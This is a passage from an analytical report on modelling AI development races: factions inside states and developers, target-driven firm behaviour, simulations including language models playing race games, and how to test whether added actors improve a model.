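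The summit's main AI result was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent insists that the agreement has nothing to do with the competition for AI supremacy. A modeller should therefore leave each state's race gain unchanged unless later evidence shows that the agreement reduces the risk or builds trust.

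### What is known about factions in China

There is much less evidence of comparable divisions in China. According to Croucher, Chinese regulators pressed technology companies to stop ordering Nvidia's H20 chip after Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. This suggests that companies wanted chips that regulators did not want them to buy. Lutnick's remark may also have helped Chinese supporters of self-reliance, which would be a clear cross-border effect. But the reports don't show who argued for the restriction, whether anyone senior objected, or whether the regulators were simply following Xi's orders.

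Official statements are even weaker evidence of internal divisions. Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, according to the state news agency's account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the same week. A government with a single strategy could easily do both, so the difference is not evidence of a dovish leader and a hawkish ministry.

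This is too little information to assign Chinese factions a C or an aggregation rule. A modeller can instead treat China as a single player whose C is unknown and check how much the uncertainty matters. China races at C = 10 and pauses at C = 90, whatever happens in Washington. The American dispute affects its choice only at C = 30. If all three values are equally likely, raising China's estimate of the chance that America races from 26% to 32% raises the chance that China races from one in three to two in three.

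## Modelling developers that follow targets and routines

The factions in the models so far all compare the payoffs from racing and pausing. Managers at an AI developer may instead check whether recent results were good enough, and change course only if they weren't. Such a developer may ignore a treaty offer that changes the payoffs, yet start racing after a rival's launch that doesn't change them.

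The standard theory of organisations that follow targets and routines comes from *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) by Richard Cyert and James March, whose work also shaped Allison's organisational process model.

### A coalition with several goals

Cyert and March treat a firm as a coalition of managers, staff, shareholders, suppliers and customers who want different things. They never agree on one overall goal, so they settle for a list of targets, such as a sales figure, a profit margin and a research budget, which managers attend to in turn. At an AI developer, the sales team may get its way in spring because revenue is low, and the safety team in autumn after an accident. The developer can therefore change whether it puts speed or safety first, even if nobody has gained or lost power.

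A shortfall against a target triggers what Cyert and March call problemistic search. Managers look for a remedy, usually close to the problem and to what the firm already does, and take the first satisfactory one. Suppose a developer scores 58 on the measure its managers watch, and their target is 62. Three remedies come up in this order:

1. Making the chatbot respond faster would add 3 points.
2. Skipping the last round of safety tests would add 5.
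3. Retraining the model on better data would add 9 without any extra danger.

The managers reject faster responses because 61 is still too low. They then skip the tests, reach 63 and stop looking. An optimising firm would have compared all three remedies and chosen the retraining.

Cyert and March also describe organisational slack, the resources a firm has beyond what it needs to keep its coalition together. Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power and needs 85 to keep its customers, researchers and investors satisfied. The other 15 might go to long safety experiments that only the safety team wants. If a rival's launch makes customers more demanding, and satisfying them takes another 12 units, only 3 are left for the experiments, even though nobody has decided that safety matters less. Slack can also support speculative research, so a rich developer may start risky projects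 when it is meeting all its targets.

### How a rival's score moves the target

An aspiration level is the performance that an organisation's managers regard as satisfactory. It changes with experience, and one simple rule is:

next target = ½ × old target + ½ × (own score + rival's score)/2

Suppose two developers score 58 and 62. The trailing developer's target is 60, the average of the two scores, so it doesn't change. The rival then releases a model that scores 70.

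| | Target | Shortfall | Target if only its own score counts | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the release | 60 | 2 | 60 | 2 |
| One period later | 62 | 4 | 59 | 1 |
| Two periods later | 63 | 5 | 58.5 | 0.5 |
| Eventually | 64 | 6 | 58 | 0 |

The trailing developer still scores 58 throughout. If its managers looked only at their own results, their target would settle at 58. Because they also look at the rival's results, the shortfall from their target grows until it is half the gap between the two developers' scores.

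This could make a pause harder to achieve. If the managers race whenever the shortfall exceeds 3 and the rival stops at 70, the trailing developer keeps racing until it reaches 64. Confirmation from inspectors that the rival had stopped would not change this, because the managers are reacting to the existing gap and not to a fear of falling further behind.

Real targets may adjust at a different speed. Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, estimated that Japanese shipbuilders gave their old target a weight of only 0.1 to 0.3, depending on the measure of profit. With a weight of 0.1, the trailing developer's target would rise from 60 to 63.6 in one period. Managers may also keep separate targets for their firm's own history and its rivals' results, instead of blending the two. Bromiley and Harris, in *A Comparison of Alternative Measures of Organizational Aspirations*, found moderate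 support for models with separate targets. One period after the release, the trailing developer would be 1 point short of the target based on its history and 12 points short of its rival.

### Whether a shortfall makes a developer bolder

Researchers disagree about what managers do when they miss a target. Cyert and March's theory implies that they take more risks to close the gap. Others argue that a shortfall feels like a threat, which makes people rigid and cautious.

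March and Zur Shapira proposed in 1987 that these views can be reconciled if managers shift their attention between the target and the survival point, the level of performance at which the firm fails. They take risks when they focus on the target and avoid them when they focus on survival. Audia and Greve add that managers focus on whichever point is closer, and that a firm with more resources has a lower survival point.

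| Developer scoring 58 | Survival point | Response when the target is 60 | Response when the target is 62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 40 | Takes risks | Takes risks |
| Poor | 55 | Takes risks | Avoids risks |

When the rival's release raises the target from 60 to 62, the poor developer moves closer to failure than to its target. The same release can therefore make one developer bolder and another more cautious.

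The leaders in Downs and Rocke's model gamble because caution cannot save them, but a struggling firm can still survive by being careful.

In these models, caution means avoiding financial risk to the firm. Safety tests cost money and delay sales, so managers who fear bankruptcy might skip them and regard that as the safe choice. A modeller therefore has to work out separately how a commercial risk affects the chance of a catastrophe.

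### Evidence on research and risk

The theory had little empirical support for its first 30 years, according to INSEAD's *Performance is Not a Predictor of Change* (2020). In 1993, Henrich Greve noticed that he could link radio stations' changes of format to how their performance compared with their aspirations. In *A behavioral theory of R&D expenditures and innovations* (2003), he found that shipbuilders spent relatively less on research and launched fewer innovations when they were performing well, and spent more on research when they had more slack. *The impacts of performance relative to analyst forecasts* (2012) cites other studies with similar results for research spending.

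These studies usually measure research spending as a share of sales, which can rise without the firm deciding to change its research spending. If a firm keeps spending 10 on research while its sales fall from 100 to 80, the share rises from 10% to 12.5%.

Audia and Greve's study of risk avoids this problem by looking at investment in factories. They followed 11 shipbuilders from 1974 to 1995, giving 178 yearly observations. Their estimates imply that when return on equity fell another ten percentage points below target, the smallest firm had about 7% less machinery than it would otherwise have had, and the largest had about 31% more. The estimate for the largest firm depends heavily on one company, Mitsubishi, and using return on assets instead gave weaker evidence that large firms expanded their factories overall.

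Falling behind other shipbuilders had no significant effect, although Greve had found strong effects of this kind among radio stations. Audia and Greve suggest that shipyards are too different for managers to compare them closely. AI developers publish scores on the same tests, so in this respect they are probably more like radio stations than shipyards.

*Unfinished business* (2023) combined 516 results from 205 studies of search, risk-taking, research spending and other changes. On average, firms further below their targets responded more, but the effect was small, with a correlation of −0.076. If half of all firms had large shortfalls and half responded, this would mean that about 54% of the firms with large shortfalls responded, compared with 46% of the rest. The average effect above the target was not significant, so the prediction that a comfortable leader slows down has less support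 than the prediction that a trailing firm reacts.

Effects also vary a lot around the average. In *Understanding Heterogeneity in the Performance Feedback – Response Relationship*, the pooled effects ranged from −0.106 to 0.055, depending on the kind of response, the firm's age and ownership, and how turbulent its environment was. An earlier version of that meta-analysis found stronger evidence that feedback affects search than that it affects change. A rival's release may therefore lead a developer to look for new options more than to change what it does.

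### How an optimising developer would differ

In economists' models of patent races, each firm compares the cost of more effort with the expected reward. A rival's release matters only if it changes the odds of winning, the value of the prize or the firm's beliefs about them. Christopher Harris and John Vickers showed in 1987 that the leader tends to work harder than the follower, and that both work harder when they are close together.

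Suppose that in the baseline game the trailing developer has C = 50 and the leader has C = 10, and the leader's new model changes neither the prizes nor the odds. Both developers start with a target of 60, and a developer that follows targets races only if it falls short of its target by more than 3.

| | Race gain | If it optimises | Score compared with the next target | If it follows targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
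| Trailing developer, C = 50 | −1 | Pauses | 4 below | Races |
| Leader, C = 10 | +3 | Races | 8 above | Pauses |

The two methods give opposite predictions for both developers. They also differ on what would stop the trailing developer. If it follows targets, raising its managers' C would not stop it, but persuading them to judge the company against its own past results would, because that would lower the target to 59.

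### OpenAI's "code red" and other reactions

On 1 December 2025, about two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff. PPC Land reports that Gemini 3 had overtaken OpenAI's models on industry tests. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), Altman called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay work on advertising and AI agents.

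Much of this fits Cyert and March's theory. A rival's success triggered the reaction, and managers looked for a remedy close to the problem. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025) lists the aims as faster responses, better reliability and more personalisation, all improvements to an existing product. OpenAI also prioritised different goals at different times. Fortune (2025) reports that the delayed projects included major revenue sources that OpenAI was counting on to break even by 2030. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would start testing advertisements in ChatGPT after all.

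An optimising company might have done the same. If Gemini could take users who would be hard to win back, a month of work on ChatGPT was worth more than a month of work on advertising. That December, Altman told CNBC that Gemini 3 had affected OpenAI's figures less than the company had feared, which suggests he acted on a forecast before much damage appeared.

It is also unclear how much the memo sped up OpenAI's work. The company released a new model, GPT-5.2, ten days later, but OpenAI executive Fidji Simo said it had been in development for months and that the code red did not explain the timing. The memo's reported aims do not imply more danger either, and postponing AI agents may even have reduced it.

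Google's own code red, which Fortune says it declared over ChatGPT three years earlier, is better evidence of a change in risk-taking. Google had announced a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but had not released it widely, as one would expect of a comfortable leader. In January 2023 the New York Times reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI products. But ChatGPT had also shown how much people wanted chatbots, so the expected reward from releasing one had probably risen too.

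OpenAI has both sped up and delayed releases in the face of competition. In January 2025, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model, Altman said that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. That July, OpenAI postponed a model whose weights it planned to publish, saying that it needed more safety tests. On the same day, another Chinese developer, Moonshot, released a strong model with published weights. A modeller who assumed that OpenAI responded only to its rivals' scores would have expected it to bring its own release forward.

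A developer can also write its reaction to rivals into a rule. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This looks like a routine, but an optimising developer could choose the same rule if it believed a second dangerous system added less risk than the first.

### Telling targets from profit-seeking

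Sakhartov and Folta (2013), in *Rationalizing Organizational Change*, show how easily researchers can mistake optimisers for agents that follow targets. They simulated 100 agents that repeatedly chose, from five strategies, the one with the highest expected utility. The agents had no targets, but Sakhartov and Folta calculated targets for them from their past results, as researchers do with real firms, and repeated the tests from several well-known studies. The tests indicated that the agents were following targets. This can happen because past results shape both an optimiser's expectations and the targets that a researcher calculates.

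One of their remedies is to include a measure of whether another strategy had a higher expected payoff than the current one. This gave the right answer when every agent optimised and when every agent followed targets. When 60% followed targets and 40% optimised, it failed to detect the optimisers in 95% of samples of 14,000 observations. Ten AI developers making one decision a month would take more than a century to produce a sample that large.

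Another remedy is to vary the assumed speed at which targets adjust. When the agents really followed targets, the tests confirmed the effects of both their own history and their rivals' results at 12 of the 14 speeds, but the tests never confirmed both when the agents optimised.

With so few developers, internal documents would be more useful than statistics. The shipbuilding study inferred targets from published accounts. An outsider who did the same for an AI developer would also have to guess whether its managers watch test scores, weekly users or revenue. Three kinds of record would help:

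- **Targets from before the rival's release**, in board papers or bonus plans, so that the analyst cannot fit the target to the decision afterwards.
- **Forecasts from the same weeks.** If managers cut testing although their forecasts of profit, market share and risk had not changed, profit-seeking would not explain it.
- **Decisions just above and just below a target.** A developer that scores 61.9 against a target of 62 has almost the same prospects as one that scores 62.1. If only the lower-scoring developer rushes its next release, its managers are probably following the target, unless bonuses or loan terms depend on reaching it.

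## Simulating races between divided developers and states

One developer with one target and one rival is easy to analyse by hand. Suppose instead that ten developers each contain five factions, which gain or lose influence after every release. If influence is measured in tenths, five factions can share it in 1,001 ways, and the ten developers together have about 10^30 possible starting points. In an agent-based simulation, the modeller gives each actor a rule for what to do next, and a computer calculates what happens as the actors react to one another.

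Simulation is most useful when there are many factions, their influence changes over time, and they adapt by simple rules instead of calculating a best response. Algebra is preferable when it can solve the problem, because a formula covers every parameter value, while a simulation covers only the values tested. Bendor and Moe (1985), in *An Adaptive Model of Bureaucratic Politics*, turned to simulation because adding a third kind of actor to the usual two made the equations hard to solve. They concede that running a simulation cannot prove that it will never behave differently.

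### A race simulated by hand

The procedure has six steps. The example uses two states, each containing only the C = 10 and C = 90 factions of the baseline game.

1. Define the agents. Here the hawks have a race gain of +3 and the doves one of −5.
2. Choose the internal decision rule. Each state adds up its factions' race gains, weighted by their influence. If the hawks' weight is w, the sum is 3w − 5(1 − w) = 8w − 5, so the state races if w exceeds 0.625.
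3. Specify the interaction. The states choose at the same time, and each then sees what the other did.
4. Specify what changes between rounds. The hawks' weight rises by 0.1 after the rival races and falls by 0.1 after it pauses, but stays between 0 and 1. In a model of a developer, missing an aspiration level could shift the weights instead.
5. Run the model from many starting points, and many times from each if chance plays a part.
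6. Test its sensitivity by changing the assumptions one at a time.

| Hawks' starting weights | Round 1 | New weights | Round 2 | After that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | Both race | 0.8 and 0.8 | Both race | Both race forever |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | Both pause | 0.5 and 0.5 | Both pause | Both pause forever |
| 0.7 and 0.6 | Only the first races | 0.6 and 0.7 | Only the second races | They take turns forever |

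At the start of the third run, the first state chooses like a single player with C = 34, and the second like one with C = 42. If those values stayed fixed, the first state would always race and the second would always pause. But each state's choice changes who has influence in the other, so they swap roles every round.

Trying every pair of starting weights from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, gives 121 runs. Both states end up pausing in the 85 runs where the two weights add up to 1.2 or less, and racing in the 28 where they add up to 1.4 or more. In the other 8, where the total is 1.3, they keep taking turns. Only the total matters because, while one state races and the other pauses, one weight falls by as much as the other rises. If hawks start with complete control of one state (a weight of 1) and a weight of 0.2 in the other, the first state races alone for four rounds and then both pause.

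A temporary treaty can also have a lasting effect. Suppose both states have raced for so long that the hawks' weight is 1 in each. If a treaty makes both pause for four rounds, the weight falls to 0.6 and they keep pausing after the treaty expires. If it lasts only three rounds, the weight falls to 0.7 and the race resumes. With fixed players whose C is below 40, the race would resume no matter how long the treaty lasted.

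The sensitivity tests show that the alternating result is fragile. Suppose the states move one after the other, with hawks starting at 0.7 in one and 0.6 in the other. If the more hawkish state goes first, it races, the other state's hawks rise to 0.7, and both race from then on. If the more dovish state goes first, both end up pausing. A single misunderstanding can also end the alternation. A racing state that mistakes its rival's pause for a race sets off a lasting race, and a pausing state that mistakes a race for a pause sets off a lasting pause. If such mistakes are rare and equally likely, about half of the runs in a large sample should end in a lasting race and half in a lasting pause, so reporting a single run would be misleading.

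### Bendor and Moe's divided government

Bendor and Moe simulated a government agency that protects consumers from businesses. The same structure could describe an agency that inspects AI developers.

A legislature of 101 members sets the agency's budget. Each member chooses a change of up to 10% in either direction, and the median choice takes effect. The agency then decides what share of its budget to spend on enforcement. Consumers benefit from enforcement and businesses bear its costs, and each group uses money and votes to support or oppose legislators.

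Everyone in the model adjusts by trial and error instead of calculating the best available action. A legislator who moves towards a larger budget goes further if the move gained support and turns back if it lost support. The agency adjusts its enforcement spending the same way, by checking whether its last change left it better off.

With Bendor and Moe's numbers, businesses spend 10 + 0.0046E² on politics when enforcement is E, and consumers spend 50 + E − 0.002E². These are equal when E is about 184. Below that level, consumers outspend businesses and legislators gain by raising the budget, while above it legislators gain by cutting the budget. This pushes enforcement towards 184, although 150 would be best for society. The simulation shows whether enforcement reaches 184.

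| What the agency wants | First change to its enforcement share | Final enforcement | Final budget | Final enforcement share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A larger budget | Up | 184 | 249 | 74% |
| A larger budget | Down | Near 0 | Keeps growing | Near 0 |
| A larger budget, but it adapts slowly | Down | 184 | 360 | 51% |
| A larger budget and spare money | Up | Near 0 | Keeps growing | Near 0 |
| A larger budget and spare money, with oversight | Up | 184 | 371 | 50% |
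| Enforcement of 300 | Up | 184 | 196 | 94% |
| Enforcement of 100 | Up | Moves between 100 and 184 | Keeps growing | Near 0 |

The first two agencies have the same goal and differ only in their first move, which is random. Enforcement starts at 80, so the legislature raises the budget whatever the agency does. Each agency wrongly concludes that its first move earned the increase, and repeats it. Bendor and Moe call this superstitious learning. An agency that adapts slowly overcomes this because its budget grows faster than its enforcement share falls. Enforcement eventually passes 184, the legislature cuts the budget, and the agency learns that doing less does not always bring a larger budget.

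Oversight works even though the legislature knows almost nothing about the agency. Legislators hold hostile hearings only when they gave the agency more money and enforcement then fell. Without oversight, they cannot control an agency that wants little enforcement, because they can raise its budget but cannot make it spend the money on enforcement. An AI safety agency run by opponents of regulation could similarly take a larger budget and carry out fewer inspections. When Bendor and Moe made consumers pay for the agency through taxes, the runaway budgets disappeared. However, the agency that started by reducing its enforcement share still settled at an enforcement level of only 56.

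The government in this model is internally divided because the agency and 101 legislators make separate choices. The agency and the two interest groups are each a single actor, and the model has no foreign rival. A modeller could build a race from two such governments by letting enforcement slow each country's AI programme.

### Evolutionary races

In evolutionary game theory, strategies spread because players copy others who are doing well. In 2020, The Anh Han and colleagues used this approach to model AI races. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) extended their model to networks of developers.

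Developers compete in pairs. A safe developer always takes precautions, while an unsafe one never does and works s times as fast. An unsafe developer loses everything with probability p. If the prize B is large and close, smaller earnings along the way hardly matter, and the average payoffs are proportional to these:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | B/2 | 0 |
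| Unsafe developer | (1 − p)sB | (1 − p)sB/2 |

Speed multiplies the payoff because a faster developer collects the prize sooner. Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if p is above 1 − 1/s. But safety is expected to spread only if it earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires p above 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, these cutoffs are 33% and 78%. When p is between them, unsafe development takes over even though everyone would be better off if all were safe.

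Cimpeanu and colleagues then placed 1,000 developers on networks in which a few hubs had many rivals and most developers had few. At each step, a randomly chosen developer compared its total payoff with a neighbour's. If the neighbour's payoff was higher by d, the developer copied the neighbour's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^−d), which is 99% when d is 5. The researchers ran each setting 25 times on each of ten networks. Between the two cutoffs, unsafe development was much less common than when every developer competed with every other. A grid in which each developer had four neighbours made almost no difference, so the reduction came from the hubs.

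The effect largely disappeared, however, when Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of rivals. In the main version, a hub with 50 rivals runs 50 races and can win 50 prizes, so its neighbours are quick to copy it. This setup may fit companies that compete in many separate markets, but it fits the leading AI developers less well because they are mostly competing for the same lead.

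The hubs also strongly influenced the others. In long races, making the single largest hub permanently safe usually made the whole population safe, even when the risk was so low that faster development would have been better for everyone.

Each of these developers acts as a single unit, following one strategy until it copies another. The model does not represent who inside a company wanted or resisted the change.

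### Language models as players

Some newer simulations let language models choose the actions. In one open-source project, Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek's model each play the company that made them over three simulated years. Each year, a company can take up to two of seven actions, such as buying computing power, lobbying its government or weakening a competitor. Panels of language models check the actions, score the results and adjust the values of the United States and China. Global prosperity scores were higher in runs where the companies exchanged messages. The scoring formula also heavily influenced what the companies did. They bought more computing power when it gave more weight to resources, and showed more restraint when it gave more weight to alignment. Each company is a single player with one set of values, and the project offers no evidence that the models behave like the people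 who run these companies.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., 2026) compares language models with people who had played the same race game. The game has two companies, which again are not internally divided. In every round, each company chooses safe development, which moves it forward by 1, or unsafe development, which moves it forward by 1.5 and brings a larger immediate payoff. After the fifth round, the race has a 20% chance of ending each round. The company in front at the end wins 100, but it may then lose everything it has earned. The chance of that loss is the share of rounds in which it chose unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

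People chose unsafe development 56% of the time in the first five rounds. The language models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

The human results also raise doubts about the evolutionary approach. An evolutionary model of this game predicts that unsafe play will fall from 98% to 2% when the maximum risk rises from 60% to 90%. In their experiment with people, Elias Fernández Domingos and Han found no clear difference between those two conditions. Participants instead responded to their opponent's last move and to whether they were ahead or behind. The comparison is indirect, because the model describes which strategies survive repeated copying, while the participants played a single short race.

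### Role-playing a race

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which people act as rival governments and AI companies. It is not an agent-based simulation, because the players make their own decisions instead of a computer applying fixed behavioural rules. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) summarises what three facilitators learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

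Most games had 8 to 12 players. The standard design has four teams, two playing states and two playing technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to divide its AI research effort, and it may keep some of these choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice.

The company teams spent a lot of time trying to persuade governments that AI safety mattered, but often gave it low priority in their own research. They typically put most of their effort into new capabilities until the most advanced AI was close, then rushed to add the missing safety work or tried to get governments to pay for it. Although the facilitator in almost all the games explicitly gave the team about to deploy such a system the option to wait, no team delayed because of imminent safety concerns.

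This gap between words and actions does not show that the companies were internally divided. The same two or three people usually made both the public statements and the research decisions, so a single player seeking favourable treatment from governments could have produced the same gap. In a real company, the gap might instead arise because, for example, a policy team sincerely promises caution while a product team controls the budget. One way to tell these explanations apart is to check whether the company keeps talking about safety after governments stop rewarding such talk. A company that was only seeking favours should stop, while a sincere policy team should continue.

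The game represents domestic politics mainly through its rules. The American team faces an election every two turns and may need to pass an extra dice check, representing opposition in Congress, before nationalising a company. Elections that moved the presidency from Democrats to Republicans often disrupted international agreements, but the effect depended on how players imagined a new Republican president would behave.

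The findings warrant caution, partly because the facilitators helped to design the game, decided the outcomes of players' actions and co-wrote the paper. They filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games, so many of the findings rely on memory. The designers also built in the assumption that companies would move ahead and create problems unless governments acted early. Players may also take risks that they would avoid in reality, because a disaster in the game has no real consequences.

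### Three failures and how to check for them

A simulation may produce a result because that result is built into the update rule. In the hand-run example, a rival's racing strengthens hawks, but it could instead frighten the public and strengthen doves. The next table reverses the rule, so the hawks' weight falls by 0.1 after the rival races and rises by 0.1 after it pauses.

| Hawks' starting weights | Original rule | Reversed rule |
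|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | Both race forever | Both race, then both pause, and so on |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | Both pause forever | Both pause, then both race, and so on |
| 0.7 and 0.6 | They take turns forever | The first races forever and the second pauses forever |

Because changing the main rule can change the results, a modeller should run at least one plausible alternative and report which results stay the same, as Cimpeanu and colleagues did when they divided payoffs by the number of rivals. Evidence about who gained or lost office after a rival's earlier breakthroughs could also help the modeller choose the rule. If agents learn from experience, they should sometimes try a different action even after a success. Bendor and Moe note that this would make superstitious learning less likely.

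Different rules can also produce the same history. Suppose two undivided players each copy the other's last move, and start with the same moves as the states in the hand-run example. They make the same choices as the divided states in all three original runs, so the modeller cannot tell from those runs whether the states contain factions. A simulation in which the rival starts to pause can distinguish the two models. A divided state whose hawks have a weight of 0.9 keeps racing until the rival has paused three times, while a player that copies its rival stops after the first pause. The modeller can then look for a real case in which one side stopped first.

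Looking at more than one outcome also helps. Four of the agencies in Bendor and Moe's table reach the same level of enforcement on budgets ranging from 196 to 371. A reader with only the enforcement figures could not tell a zealous agency from one that wastes half its money.

The third failure is specific to simulations that use language models in place of people. In Pham and colleagues' comparison, the models tended to follow narrower and more extreme policies than the human players did. When the researchers sorted the opening rounds into 11 common patterns, all 11 appeared among the people, but three accounted for 95% of GPT-5-nano's games. Averages can hide such differences. GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe 54% of the time, close to the human 56%, but the opponent's last move, which was the best single predictor of people's choices, was a poor predictor of the model's. A modeller should therefore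 compare whole sequences of a language model's choices with those of real people before using it in their place.

The modeller should also test whether the language model understands the game. Pham and colleagues ran their main test of this on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. It was not among the seven models compared with people, so the result does not show how well those seven understood the game. Rewording the instructions is another useful check. In a separate trial, the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Changing the background story altered the choices when P meant safe, but not when Q did, although the rules were the same.

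This sensitivity makes it hard to simulate factions inside a developer. If a modeller tells one copy of a language model to be cautious and another to be bold, their disagreement would largely reflect those instructions. In the models that Pham and colleagues tested with such instructions, moving from the most cautious to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among the human players, by contrast, a measure of willingness to take risks had almost no relationship with how often they played unsafe. The modeller can check for this problem by giving every copy the same neutral instruction and seeing whether the disagreement disappears.

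## Judging whether the added actors improve the model

When models with and without factions produce the same history, as in the hand-run simulation, a modeller has no reason to choose the more complicated one. Extra actors are worth including if they make a prediction more accurate.

### The case for a simple model

A single-player model has a clear mechanism. When it fails, the modeller only has to check the payoffs, the beliefs and the rival's likely response. The model also has few free parameters (values the modeller can adjust to fit the facts), so it cannot explain every outcome after the event.

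Suppose a state decides whether to race in each of five years, when the estimated risk from each racer is 6%, 10%, 14%, 18% and 22%. Five yes-or-no decisions can form 32 patterns. A single player with a fixed but unknown C races whenever the risk is below some cutoff, so it can produce only six of them. A model with the three baseline factions can produce all 32 if the analyst can choose which faction was in charge each year, because the C = 10 faction races at all five levels of risk and the C = 90 faction at none. Such a model would fit any history, so a good fit would not be evidence for it.

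Adding actors makes a model harder to refute only when the analyst can choose each faction's C and the faction in power to fit the outcome. If the analyst fixes each C beforehand and takes the faction in power from election records, the three-faction model predicts exactly one pattern, so it is easier to refute than a single-player model whose C is unknown.

### The case for realism

A model with the wrong actors can predict a change in the wrong direction. Suppose a state decides by majority vote, and a safety campaign makes its doves more fearful but irritates its middle faction.

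| | Before the campaign | After the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| The factions' catastrophe costs | 10, 45, 90 | 10, 35, 150 |
| Average C | 48.3 | 65 |
| Race gain of a single player with the average C | −0.8 | −2.5 |
| Race gain of the middle faction | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Majority's choice | Pause | Race |

An analyst who tracked average concern would conclude that the campaign had made the pause more secure, when it had actually started a race. Jo's overshooting effect is similar, since appointing an agency head who agrees with the legislature can move policy further from what the legislature wants. In the campaign example, though, a model with a single player at the median C would have given the right answer, so choosing a better single player is sometimes enough.

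James Fearon (1998), in *Domestic Politics, Foreign Policy, and Theories of International Relations*, distinguished two things scholars mean by a domestic-political explanation. One is that politics inside a state leads it to a worse foreign policy than a unitary rational actor would choose. The other is that, apart from relative power, differences in states' institutions, cultures, economies or leaders' goals make them behave differently.

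A modeller can handle differences between states by giving each one its own C. Explaining why a state chose badly by its own standards requires more than one player within the state. In the votes on pace and chip controls, for example, all three factions ended up worse off than when they started, which a single consistent player would have avoided. But calling a policy worse requires a standard, and a divided state may not have an obvious one. A majority vote to race is a mistake if judged by the baseline factions' average C but correct if judged by their median C.

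The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita (not Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, who co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*) has long argued for looking inside states. He reasons that leaders want to stay in office, so they choose foreign policies that satisfy the people who keep them there, regardless of the national interest. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), which he wrote with three colleagues, bases much of its analysis on how many supporters a leader needs.

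Suppose a leader can spend 100 either on private rewards for supporters or on a safety programme worth 1 to each person. Private rewards are the better way to keep supporters if the leader needs only 10 of them, who would get 10 each, but the safety programme is better if the leader needs 1,000, who would get only 0.1 each. The main quantity this theory adds to the single-player model is the number of supporters the leader needs, which an outsider can estimate without looking at the leader's decision.

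In *War and Reason* (1992), Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman compared two versions of a game between two states, one in which each state's aims came from its international position and one in which they came from its domestic politics. The domestic version fitted the history of disputes between European states better. However, each state was a single player in both versions, so the result supports letting domestic politics set a state's goals, but not necessarily splitting the state into several players. They inferred how much states valued different outcomes from how similar their alliances were, which is a rough measure.

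### Walt's criticism of formal models

In *Rigor or Rigor Mortis*, Stephen Walt (1999) doubted that greater technical complexity had brought much insight. He judged formal work on international security by whether its theories were consistent and precise, original, and supported by evidence. He accepted that mathematics helps with consistency and precision, but argued that recent formal work had produced comparatively few new hypotheses and that researchers had mostly not tested them carefully.

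Because Walt concentrated on prominent and widely cited work, he thought his sample favoured the modellers, if anything. He did not compare formal models with other methods, so his article cannot show that informal theories had done any better.

The journal published several replies later that year. Bueno de Mesquita and James Morrow answered that consistency has to come first, because anyone can derive any prediction from contradictory assumptions. Robert Powell described modelling as a continuing exchange between theory and evidence, in which a model can be useful before anybody has tested it.

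Analysts needed a consistent model of a divided state to learn that a safety campaign might start a race. But consistency cannot show whether the doves in a real state have a veto or what their C is, and each added faction creates more such claims to check.

### A testing procedure

1. State what the best single-player model predicts, allowing for uncertainty and the rival's likely response.
2. Add one actor, so that any improvement has only one possible source.
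3. Name an observation on which the two models disagree.
4. Fix the new actor's preferences and powers using records from before the outcome.
5. Score both models on cases that nobody used to build them.

Case studies can suggest which actor to add. Achen (2009), in *Evaluating political decision-making models*, credits them with most of the interesting hypotheses in political science. But a case that suggested an actor cannot also serve as a test of whether adding that actor improves the model.

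Suppose an analyst has records of 20 cases in which a pausing state decided whether to start racing. In the single-player model, each state has C = 30 and races if the risk from each racer is below 12.5%. The second model adds a legislature with C = 90 that must consent, so the state races only if the risk is below 5%. The models' predictions differ only when the risk is between 5% and 12.5%.

| Estimated risk | Decisions | Single player correct | Model with a legislature correct |
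|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% or above 12.5% | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Between 5% and 12.5% | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 16 (80%) | 18 (90%) |

Fourteen of the decisions cannot distinguish the models, however impressive both totals look. On the other six, the model with a legislature is right four times and the other model twice. This is weak evidence, because random guessing would get at least four out of six right 34% of the time. Six out of six would have been stronger evidence, because random guessing would achieve that only 1.6% of the time.

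Stating forecasts as probabilities helps when there are few cases. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives racing an 80% chance scores 0.04 if the state races and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who knows nothing can score 0.25 by always saying 50%, so a model needs an average below 0.25 to improve on that. The analyst should also score a simple rule for comparison, such as "the state will do what it did last time".

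### The test on European Union decisions

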